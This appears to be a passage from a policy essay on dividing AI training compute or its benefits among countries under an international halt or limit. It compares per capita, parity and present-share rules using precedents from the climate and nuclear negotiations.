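Parity between the two powers is more natural for questions of control, such as seats on a council or numbers of inspectors, because there are two main negotiators and earlier arms control talks often settled on equal numbers. Present shares would stand out if the talks turned to limiting chips, because the first table the delegates saw would probably list each country's chips. The parties would also keep their present shares if they did nothing.

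Equal per capita shares seem less conspicuous than these three rules, because the drafts and the laws use counts of operations and chips, not of people. This ranking is a guess based on the documents. A better test would be to ask officials from many countries which rule they think the other officials expect, as Schelling suggested.

### Reasons to propose equal shares anyway

A country can benefit from making a proposal that nobody will adopt. If the talks did turn to dividing chips, India could ask for 18 per cent and justify the figure by its population. Equal shares would then give it a point at which it could credibly refuse further concessions. But this helps only if other countries want India's cooperation enough to accept that share.

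Countries with the most chips might want the agreement of countries with few. A halt has to cover every country where someone could train a dangerous model, and inspectors would need help from many governments to find existing chips. A country with few chips has less leverage than India had in the climate talks, where India's future emissions alone could undermine an agreement, but it could still host data centres for companies that wanted to escape the limit.

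Equal per capita shares could also unite a coalition. According to Epoch AI's figures, the countries other than the United States and China have 79 per cent of the world's people and about 10 per cent of the computing power. Most of them would gain if shares were set by population, and the rule would let them make a claim on behalf of their citizens instead of asking for a favour.

The coalition's weakness would be that, at a conference where every state has one vote, most of India and Nigeria's allies might prefer parity among all members to equal per capita shares. The average UN member has about 43 million people, and more than 150 of the 193 members have fewer. Each of these countries would get more under parity. India and Nigeria could offer each state a small fixed minimum and divide the rest by population, but this would make the rule more complicated.

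Third, equal shares could serve as a distant goal, as in Contraction and Convergence. Starting from 75 per cent of the computing, the United States would still have about 40 per cent halfway through the transition. Spreading the change over decades makes less sense for chips than for emissions, because chips soon become obsolete and nobody knows what a share of computing will be worth in 20 years.

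Populous countries could ask instead for a promise about what happens when a halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only once a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution. Someone would have to decide who owns that project and who benefits from it. Countries might find it easier to agree on equal shares per person before anyone knows how valuable the project will be, although those with the most computing power would still have reason to expect to gain more by waiting.

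### Sharing benefits instead of training rights

Equal per capita shares suit the benefits of AI much better than the right to train it. Iceland can do little with one twenty-thousandth of the world's training compute, but each of its inhabitants can use an equal share of money or of access to an approved model. Sharing money does not let anyone train a more dangerous system, and sharing access could do so only if the approved models were themselves dangerous to use.

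Suppose governments created a fund of $83 billion a year, or $10 for each person in the world, and each paid in according to its share of computing. The United States would pay about $62 billion and receive $3.5 billion, for a net cost of nearly $59 billion. India would receive nearly $15 billion, less whatever it paid in. This is a large transfer, but the United States would keep its chips and companies. If the cost were still too high, negotiators could halve the fund and keep the principle of equal payments per person. Halving total permitted computing, by contrast, would still leave America's equal per capita share at 4 per cent.

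Many voters in rich countries might support such a fund, as many supported the Global Climate Scheme in the surveys by Fabre and colleagues, but their views on climate may not extend to AI. They may support the fund less if they feel that polluters owe compensation and AI companies do not, or more if they are more willing to tax AI companies than their own petrol.

The existing proposals leave open the formula for sharing benefits. In his article on benefits, Miotti asks governments to cooperate in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute them globally, which is about as specific as the promises of equity in the climate convention. Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. A populous country could propose equal payments or equal access per person as the formula without changing the ceiling.

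A country that gave up training in exchange for access would depend on whoever provided it. AsiaOne reported that the American restrictions announced in November also covered data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Governments aware of this will ask what would stop a supplier from cutting them off over an unrelated dispute. Cash payments carry a similar risk, since a rich country can stop paying. Poorer countries might therefore insist that the first payments arrive when the ceiling takes effect, or that part of the approved infrastructure be on their own territory.

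### Rival equalities and delay

However, a proposal for equal shares could delay a limit that everyone needs. Roth's players found it harder to agree when there were rival equal divisions, and delegates discussing AI could defend at least four kinds of equality: the same ceiling for every model, the same total for each of two powers, the same total for every state and the same amount for every person. Proposing one more may reduce the chance of any agreement.

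Delay would be especially harmful if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the harder they will be to track. If capability per operation kept tripling every year, then after a two-year quarrel over shares, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow capabilities that take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Climate negotiators who fail one year can return the next with a smaller carbon budget, but it may be impossible to reverse the creation of a dangerous AI system.

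Some governments might support equal shares to delay the talks, as Saudi Arabia may have done at Kyoto. A government that opposed any limit on AI could do this with little harm to its reputation, since it would be arguing publicly for fairness.

Dividing a dangerous activity into shares might also encourage it, and nobody proposed equal per capita rights to use poison gas. If AI training were divided this way, a country that had never planned to train a large model might come to see its unused allowance as a waste, and would have something to lose if governments later wanted to tighten the limit.

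These are strong reasons against dividing training rights by population. They count for less against equal shares of benefits, provided the ceiling does not have to wait for them. Leaving out distribution is also risky, because countries that see the agreement as only a ban on catching up may refuse to join, as India did with the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues think that benefits and, if necessary, sanctions would bring in nearly everyone. That seems optimistic for a country as large as India, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

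### Choosing the unit and the argument

Supporters of equal shares should settle what the parties are dividing before they propose a formula. Delegates discussing a safety limit will think about models and FLOP, and a ceiling will seem natural, while delegates discussing access to AI are more likely to think about people. Supporters could ask for background papers that show spending on AI services per head, but should expect others to ask for different tables. This advice is based on Schelling's remarks about setting the stage and on experiments in which the unit changed what people thought was fair, but nobody has tested it on diplomats. The negotiators would also need to choose a census year and decide what to do about countries without the electricity or data centres to use their share.

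A promise to settle the formula later means little unless it includes a deadline. India accepted a promise without one at Kyoto, and the equitable entitlements it wanted never became a rule. Supporters of benefit sharing could let the ceiling take effect immediately but insist on a default, such as equal payments per person, that would apply if governments had not agreed on another formula within two years. This suggestion is based on a single case, and richer countries might refuse the default because it would bind them even if no further agreement were reached.

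A delegate also has to decide whether to argue from simplicity or from justice. Simplicity is a poor argument for equal shares of training compute, because a uniform ceiling is simpler. It is a better argument for equal payments, since any formula based on need would require governments to agree on how to measure need. A delegate who argues from simplicity should be ready to accept a simpler rule if someone proposes one. Simplicity is also a weak reply to an attack on equal rights, a point EcoEquity made in criticizing Alex Evans.

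The argument from justice needs changes before it can apply to AI, because companies designed and paid for the chips, whereas nobody made the atmosphere. A delegate could argue instead that a worldwide limit would make permission to train AI scarce and therefore valuable, and that nobody would have earned this extra value, since it would exist only because all countries agreed to the limit. She could also point out that everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe, including people in countries that train no AI. The first argument supports equal shares of the money the limit creates. The second supports an equal claim to protection, and perhaps a vote on the limit, more than an equal right to train.

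Each side will probably argue for the kind of equality that suits it. The United States might defend a uniform ceiling that leaves existing models in use, while China might seek parity with the United States, India might seek shares by population, and small states might seek an equal share for each country. These predictions come from what climate delegates expected of one another and from the costs in the table above. The experiments on self-serving bias suggest that many delegates would sincerely believe their own side's argument, so accusing them of cynicism probably wouldn't help.

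A chairman could ask delegations to list the weaknesses of their own case in private, which helped in the lawsuit experiment. Hiding the countries' names, as Kriss and colleagues did, would be harder, because any delegate would recognise a country with three-quarters of the world's computing power and 4 per cent of its people. But a conference could have a small group write the formula for sharing benefits before anyone calculated what each country would pay.
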